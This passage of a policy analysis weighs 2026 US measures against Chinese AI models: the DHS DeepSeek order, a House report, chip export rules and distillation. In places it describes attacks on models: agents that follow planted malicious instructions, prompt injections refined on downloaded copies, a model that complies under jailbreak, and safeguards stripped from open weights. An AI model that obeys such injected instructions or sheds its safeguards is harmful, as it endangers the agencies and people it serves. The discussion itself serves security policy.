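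The evidence for these claims is uneven. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China, so that claim is hardly in dispute. But DHS does not claim that anyone breached federal data or that Chinese authorities obtained any, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). DHS bases its claims about flaws in the app on an analysis by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile software. Those flaws don't affect anyone who runs the model without the app. DHS says only that the models "may" contain malware.

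CAISI's 2025 tests are better evidence that the models themselves could harm an agency. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were far more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American models. Letting such an agent read incoming email and open internal files would be risky wherever the model was hosted, though DeepSeek's newer models may be better at resisting such instructions.

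### Products built on DeepSeek

The most far-reaching part of the order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose an American company builds a help-desk chatbot on a downloaded DeepSeek model and runs it on servers in Ohio. The order covers that chatbot even if it never sends anything to China. For products like this, DHS can't rely on its argument about data transfers and has to use its weaker argument that the model itself might be unsafe.

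Read literally, the phrase "developed using" DeepSeek would also cover an ordinary payroll program that a supplier's programmers wrote partly with DeepSeek, or a small model they trained on DeepSeek's answers. An agency would gain little security by removing the payroll program.

Even clear cases of DeepSeek use are hard to find. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also raises this difficulty. Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic in and out, keep more logs and flag unusual activity. This should detect an employee visiting DeepSeek's website, but it probably won't detect a renamed copy of the model inside a supplier's product, because that copy doesn't need to connect to DeepSeek.

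The order doesn't apply to civilian agencies' national security systems or to systems for the most tightly restricted intelligence. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek for their own purposes. The order also names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't stop an agency from buying a product built on Moonshot's Kimi, which is a large omission if the worry is Chinese law and untrustworthy weights.

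Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days after the order was issued. They had to give a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical part of their work, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public knew of the order. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't specify how to count the days.

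As Bot Mutiny describes it, the order has no standing exception for research, unlike section 6604. That could be inconvenient for CAISI, which belongs to a civilian department and tests downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models. CAISI has an obvious case for an exception because it evaluates Chinese models for the government, but on a strict reading of the order it would have to request one.

### The House report

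The House of Representatives' inquiry into Chinese AI also began before the study. On 29 April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, announced a joint investigation. The announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. It described growing concern that Chinese developers were copying American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

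The chairmen were investigating American businesses, while the DHS order covers government offices. They first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In late July they sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). All three letters predate TeamT5's finding.

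The committees published their report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release that accompanied it, explains that the committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report has five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
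- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at that price and quality.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.
- Beijing supports open-weight releases as a way of making other countries dependent on Chinese technology.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

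The second finding is a concession from two critics of Chinese AI. It means a company using DeepSeek may have made a sensible business decision, and that a ban would leave it with a worse or more expensive product.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations from the committees. They want the United States to develop its own open-weight models and to test Chinese ones systematically. They also want suppliers to provide an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product. This would help agencies find the models they need to remove, a problem DHS has left to them. The committees would also bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

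That last recommendation would expand the DHS approach so that it covers every Chinese developer and applies to companies that run infrastructure but sell nothing to the government.

The study came too late to prompt this investigation, but it appeared three months before the report and could have influenced its conclusions. In their foreword, the chairmen begin their discussion of hacking with other evidence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete exploits by itself, and someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen then call South Korea, where a hacker had just used a DeepSeek model against banks, "an early warning".

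Like TeamT5's finding, this part of the foreword is about the danger of hackers using a model that anyone can download. Rules about what federal contractors may use don't reduce that danger. The recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences are much more relevant to it.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

Moolenaar's bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would go further than the DHS order. It would keep federal systems free of AI models from any country that the United States classes as a foreign adversary, so agencies could no longer replace DeepSeek with Kimi. In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), a House Select Committee on China statement of 19 October, Moolenaar described what the bill would do "if passed", so it was not yet law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have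 to reintroduce it.

Moolenaar did not cite TeamT5 in the same statement, although he was welcoming a DeepSeek ban eight weeks after the Bloomberg story. He relied on his committee's own 2025 investigation, which he said had shown how China uses DeepSeek to spy, steal and get round export controls on chips. DHS also cites a House select committee report, probably the one from that investigation. So the American case for a ban was largely complete well before the study, and its supporters had little need for new evidence.

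### Would a ban have stopped the attacks?

Nothing in TeamT5's cases suggests that a procurement ban would have made a difference. Groups such as Grimfengxi and Teleboyi didn't need their victims to use DeepSeek. The hackers could get the model from its developer or from any site that hosts a copy, and Western purchasing rules don't apply to them.

Taiwan's government had barred DeepSeek from official systems about 18 months before TeamT5, which mostly sees attacks in and around Taiwan, reported that attacks had doubled. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek just as early, but this didn't hinder the hacker who attacked the banks in September 2026. The bans may well have achieved their purpose, though, which was to protect official data.

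A ban could affect hackers indirectly by reducing DeepSeek's income, which might slow its development of better models. The effect of a federal ban is probably tiny, because American agencies are a small part of the world market and a supplier who downloads the weights may pay DeepSeek nothing. Hackers can also keep using the models already released.

TeamT5's finding could support a ban in one way. A group that uses DeepSeek every day will learn how it fails. If an agency's agent runs on the same model, the group can test malicious instructions on a downloaded copy for months without being noticed, then send the agency only the ones that work. Hackers could do the same with an American open-weight model, though, so this is a reason to be careful with all downloadable models that handle sensitive work. DHS did not make this argument in the reasons Bot Mutiny quotes.

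### The supporters' best reply

Supporters of procurement bans can accept all of this and still defend the bans. A ban on a foreign supplier can be worthwhile without stopping foreign hackers if it keeps sensitive data away from a company that Chinese authorities can compel to hand it over. DeepSeek's hosted service clearly carries that risk, and agencies can easily avoid it by using something else.

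The chairmen also make an argument about timing, comparing Chinese AI with equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect the problem to be worse with AI, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They argue that replacing those products can take months of work.

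Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Smalley that he doesn't expect the market to solve this, because companies and utilities will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost", and that China knows it. On this view, the government has to act before the models become common, while a ban is still cheap.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its maker for years, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. How hard a model is to replace also depends on how a company uses it. A company that sends ordinary questions to a hosted model can often switch to another supplier in days, but one that has retrained a Chinese model on its own data would have to repeat that work on a different model and test everything again.

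Dependence could still become a problem for companies that want each new version. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm that built its products around regular Chinese releases would then have to pay more or fall behind.

### Objections from companies and from Beijing

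Companies that use Chinese models defend them mainly on cost. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI start-up Lindy have publicly promoted the models as a way to save money, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot, a technology forum. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond when Smalley asked them about the House report.

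The chairmen acknowledged to DoorDash that American companies may choose Chinese open-weight models for their capability, lower cost and greater customisation, as quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). CAISI's cost comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with a similar American model supports the point about cost.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argued that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower AI costs. The DHS order threatens those benefits only for federal agencies and their suppliers. The House committees' proposal for critical infrastructure would affect many more firms, including some that have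 never held a federal contract.

A broad ban could also hurt security teams. Their work often requires exploit code and other material that a hosted American model may refuse to produce, and an open-weight model lets them work without sending a client's secrets to anyone. An anonymous committee aide quoted in the report on Slashdot said the investigation was considering whether companies and "cyber defenders" had a good enough American alternative. If they don't, a broad ban would take a useful tool from defenders but not from attackers. A research exception like the one in section 6604 would help if it covered routine defensive work as well as formal studies.

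Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the DHS order at a briefing on 20 October, saying that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes quote, Mao did not address DHS's claims about Chinese law or data stored in China. Neither the notice nor the TechCrunch story that Bot Mutiny cites includes a statement from DeepSeek.

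## Could export controls or limits on open-weight models keep such tools from hackers?

None of the measures that Washington adopted or debated in 2026 would take DeepSeek away from hackers who already have a copy. Limits on chips and on distillation could weaken or delay the next Chinese models, which would give defenders time to prepare. But the officials behind these limits mostly want to protect America's lead in AI, and they had begun work on most of the limits before TeamT5's finding came out.

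### What a long job costs

TeamT5 believes hackers avoid Moonshot's Kimi K3 because it is expensive to run. If so, governments might hope to make other models too expensive for hackers by limiting the supply of chips.

NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story gives no prices for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek, but invented prices can illustrate the reasoning. An agent usually re-reads its earlier work before each step, so it reads a lot of text. If a job takes 500 steps and the agent reads an average of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at each one, the job uses 50 million tokens.

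| Invented example | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.50 | $5 |
| Cost of one job | $25 | $250 |
| Cost of 400 jobs | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Jobs for $10,000 | 400 | 40 |

If one model costs ten times as much per token as another, it is the better buy only if each job is more than ten times as likely to succeed, or if it needs far fewer tokens. If the cheaper model breaks into one target in 100, the more expensive one has to break into more than one in ten. A group working through hundreds of ordinary targets would therefore choose the cheaper model.

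For a group targeting one well-defended ministry, $250 is a small price for a better chance of getting in. Some groups already pay far more for tools. The start-up in CyCraft's screenshots charged at least $44,500. So if TeamT5 is right about Kimi K3, the cost probably rules the model out for mass campaigns but not for a few chosen targets.

If a chip shortage doubled both prices, the cheaper job would cost $50, still far less than the more expensive one cost before the shortage, and hackers would have even more reason to stay with the cheaper model. But a group with a fixed budget could attack only half as many targets, which would matter because TeamT5's finding is about the number of attacks.

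Chinese developers' prices might not closely follow the cost of chips. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese AI wrote that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. A subsidised developer can absorb some of the extra cost, and a state-affiliated hacking group can ask for a bigger budget.

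### The chip rule of 19 November

American export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years they allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent secured 15,000 through a Japanese provider.

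A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, closes much of this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those places.

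"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computing the chips can do. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide to an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 such chips.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading work over several sites that function as one. It also covers chips inside foreign-made equipment, and chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers only after buying them. Operators of data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned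 customers.

The rule has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared.

A hacking group needs far fewer chips than the threshold of 760. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and the text it is processing. Many hackers need no chips of their own because they use a developer's online service, as the operator in Zhuhai did, or buy access through a reseller.

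China also has plenty of chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached the country. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. China can also import some less restricted chips legally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for H200-class chips would be refused with case-by-case review.

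The rule is more likely to affect the companies that build the models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, and the threshold covers clusters of that size. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad. That would make some sense, because a company can answer users' requests from many small, unconnected sites. Hackers could still use existing models, but new ones might arrive later.

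Delaying the release of more capable open-weight models could help defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models now match the hacking abilities that the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, had four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the closed models before everyone can download something similar. If scarce chips restored the longer gap, defenders would gain two or three months.

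That is a reasonable argument for the rule, but the bureau's announcement doesn't mention hacking (BIS, 2026). The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The idea also predates TeamT5's finding, since the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September.

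The November rule also removed an export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that wider rule. Removing the category makes little difference to DeepSeek, because American export controls on weights mainly concern American technology leaving the country and can't stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its own model.

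### Chip bills in the defence act

Congress may soon go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, but they had not yet released the full text or voted on it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what the bills would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
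- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The Chip Security Act addresses chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in a Senate hearing on 3 December that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Tracking could reveal that a shipment of thousands of chips is missing, but it would be much less useful against a group that needs one server and can rent it under a false name.

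The MATCH Act would probably take longest to have an effect, but it could matter most. As long as China can make its own advanced chips, a ban on Nvidia's products gives Chinese manufacturers a larger market. Restricting chipmaking machines would slow those manufacturers too. Negotiators have already softened this part of the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

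The export measures before Congress predate the August study. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on 17 July, more than five weeks before Bloomberg's story, that lawmakers were moving three China-focused export measures into the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summed up their purpose as keeping chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and knowing where exported chips go, without mentioning hackers.

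### Distillation

American officials also want to limit what Chinese developers learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. The developer doesn't need the strong model's parameters. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as The Express Tribune (2026) notes. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

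On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the subject, AA26-251A. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a summary for American water utilities, lists the six companies accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai.

The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government is "likely" aware of it. The companies allegedly spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that disguise who is asking. Some requests went through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that help customers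 get around geographic restrictions.

The agencies also make the larger claim that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development, according to CyberScoop. The published counts of exchanges don't establish that. Anthropic said in February that it had traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which is strong evidence that the companies wanted Claude's answers. To find out how much of a model's ability came from those answers, someone would have to train a similar model without them, or at least know what else was in the training data.

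Even if distillation contributed a great deal, stopping it would affect only future models, because existing DeepSeek models would keep any abilities they gained from Claude. The next model might be weaker at programming and therefore at writing exploits. But hackers already accept a model well short of the best because it is cheap, so a modest loss of ability might not put them off.

The advisory's recommendations could affect some hackers more directly. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists three steps for American developers: detecting and countering distillation, changing the responses that suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence with each other. Hackers buy access through resellers too, so American companies that learn to spot resellers' accounts will probably find some hackers among the customers.

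Better policing of American services would mainly protect American models. A hacker who lost access to Claude could turn to DeepSeek, as Unit 42 thinks the Zhuhai operator did when American safeguards got in the way. It might therefore increase the share of hacking done with DeepSeek, even while reducing the total.

The advisory appeared 15 days after the TeamT5 story and named DeepSeek first, so readers could easily connect the two. But the accusation was older. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that on 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had sent agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. In the passages of the advisory that Defense One and CyberScoop quote, the issuing agencies complain of lost capabilities and a threat to America's technological leadership, not of hackers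 using the resulting models.

Others have connected distillation with security. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June that the United States can't let its own progress strengthen China's national security apparatus (CNAS, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese organisations already use distilled models, or have proposed using them, for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Proposals in research papers are weaker evidence than the logs TeamT5 obtained, but they suggest that interest in distilled models extends beyond a few hacking groups.

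### What the Entity List can do

The US could punish companies for distillation by putting them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The government often refuses these licences, so listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and the tools that go with them.

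Congress is also considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill introduced by Bill Huizenga that would punish foreign organisations for extracting capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats American complaints about distillation as a sign that future export controls and sanctions will target models and algorithms more directly.

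The Entity List did not stop Zhipu, which was already on it, from releasing the model that American officials consider the most capable open-weight hacking tool so far. Supporters of listing can still fairly argue, on grounds of deterrence and competition, that a company shouldn't profit from copying American models and then buy American chips to run the copies.

Zhipu's success shows that a listed company can still build a strong model and give it away. The list restricts what a company may receive from American suppliers, not what it may publish. But Zhipu might have done even better with unrestricted access to American technology, so its success doesn't prove that the listing had no effect. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, presents an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, as the outcome that export controls were supposed to prevent, though controls can slow a company without stopping it.

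### Zhipu's newest model

Three assessments show how quickly Zhipu has caught up:

| Zhipu's model | Who assessed it | Comparable American model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, the older Opus 4.5 on other tests |
| Newest model, September 2026 | An American developer, as cited by the House chairmen | Mythos Preview, April 2026, on building exploits |

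CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when Zhipu released it, and AISI found it was the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests. On the broader evaluations, GLM-5.2 was closer to Anthropic's models from before Mythos. Some early headlines overstated its abilities. The one on Sivesind's article, for example, said GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. That comparison came from targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities, which is only one part of an attack.

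The next model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. On 14 August Zhipu warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* records that Zhipu then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them for almost any purpose.

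The House chairmen don't name Zhipu's newest model, but they probably mean GLM-5.3. They note that Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier, and that NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far.

These findings are a strong reason not to aim measures at DeepSeek alone. GLM-5.3 has fewer than half of GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters, so it is probably cheaper to run as well as better at hacking. The hacker behind the attacks on South Korean banks had already used it in some sessions.

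A model's reputation and price can be poor guides to its hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on testing by two governments, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks, although Moonshot claims that it is on a par with leading Western models. Hackers who avoid Kimi K3 because of its cost may therefore be giving up little useful capability.

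### The case for restricting Chinese models

The House chairmen make the most detailed case for restriction and cite hacking, including the attacks on South Korean banks. They argue that Washington can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind, at least in cybersecurity.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a dangerous one can only be stopped before release. But Congress has little power over whether a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou releases a model. It could order American websites to remove Chinese weights, but that would inconvenience American users most, since Chinese hackers could download the same files from a Chinese site.

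Developers can choose to hold a model back, and Zhipu's two-week delay and DeepSeek's new approval policy show that they have begun to consider it. Beijing could also require it by restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, a step it has reportedly considered.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, many foreign criminals couldn't get the newest ones. The groups in TeamT5's study probably still could, because they work for or alongside the Chinese state. Western researchers might lose the chance to examine the models those groups use.

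### Security standards instead of bans

Governments could instead set security standards for models and the companies that host them, regardless of country. A ban on Chinese models doesn't cover an American model that is just as easy to misuse, and it penalizes a Chinese developer that has done careful work. A standard gives every developer a reason to improve. DeepSeek's decision to commission an outside safety assessment suggests that at least one Chinese company cares how its models perform.

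Many companies sell online access to open-weight models they didn't develop. A government could require those in its territory to keep logs, watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts. That would restore some of the supervision over hackers that developers lose when they publish a model's weights.

These measures would not affect a group that runs the model on its own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations using a downloaded model must handle access controls, logging and monitoring themselves. A bank can do that and prove it to a regulator, but a hacking group has no reason to.

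A standard would also need demanding tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused FAR.AI's plain requests but complied under attack, so it would easily have passed a standard that tested only plain requests. The House committees' warning about what ordinary tests miss is a good reason for harder ones, and it could apply to models from other countries too.

Standards would mainly benefit the people and companies that use AI, by giving them safer products. The argument for standards would be just as good if Chinese hackers had never used DeepSeek.

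### American open-weight models

In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees found no American alternative that matches the Chinese models on both price and performance, and they want one.

Good American models that companies can download are probably the most practical answer to dependence on Chinese technology. If these models are available at a similar price, companies have less reason to build their products on Kimi or DeepSeek, and the government has less need for bans.

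Hackers could download the American model too and strip its safeguards. If it were cheaper and better than DeepSeek, some hackers would probably switch to it. The Star presents the bill as part of a race with China, and the bill could help the United States win the race for customers.

### Open models for defenders

People who protect networks also have reasons to want capable open-weight models. They can run a downloaded model without sending sensitive files outside their organisation, and researchers can use one even if they work in countries or small firms that American developers haven't approved for their strongest tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

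Critics reply that attackers benefit sooner. An attacker with a new model can start looking for flaws immediately, while a defender with the same model also has to fix the flaws it finds, test the fixes and install them on every affected machine. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with free models, but that doesn't make his concern unreasonable.

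Zhipu tried to give defenders a head start by letting vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before releasing the weights. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws, but organisations often take much longer to install the fixes, as happened with the long-exploited WinRAR flaw. A longer delay would help more, provided software makers used it to fix their products and customers installed the updates.
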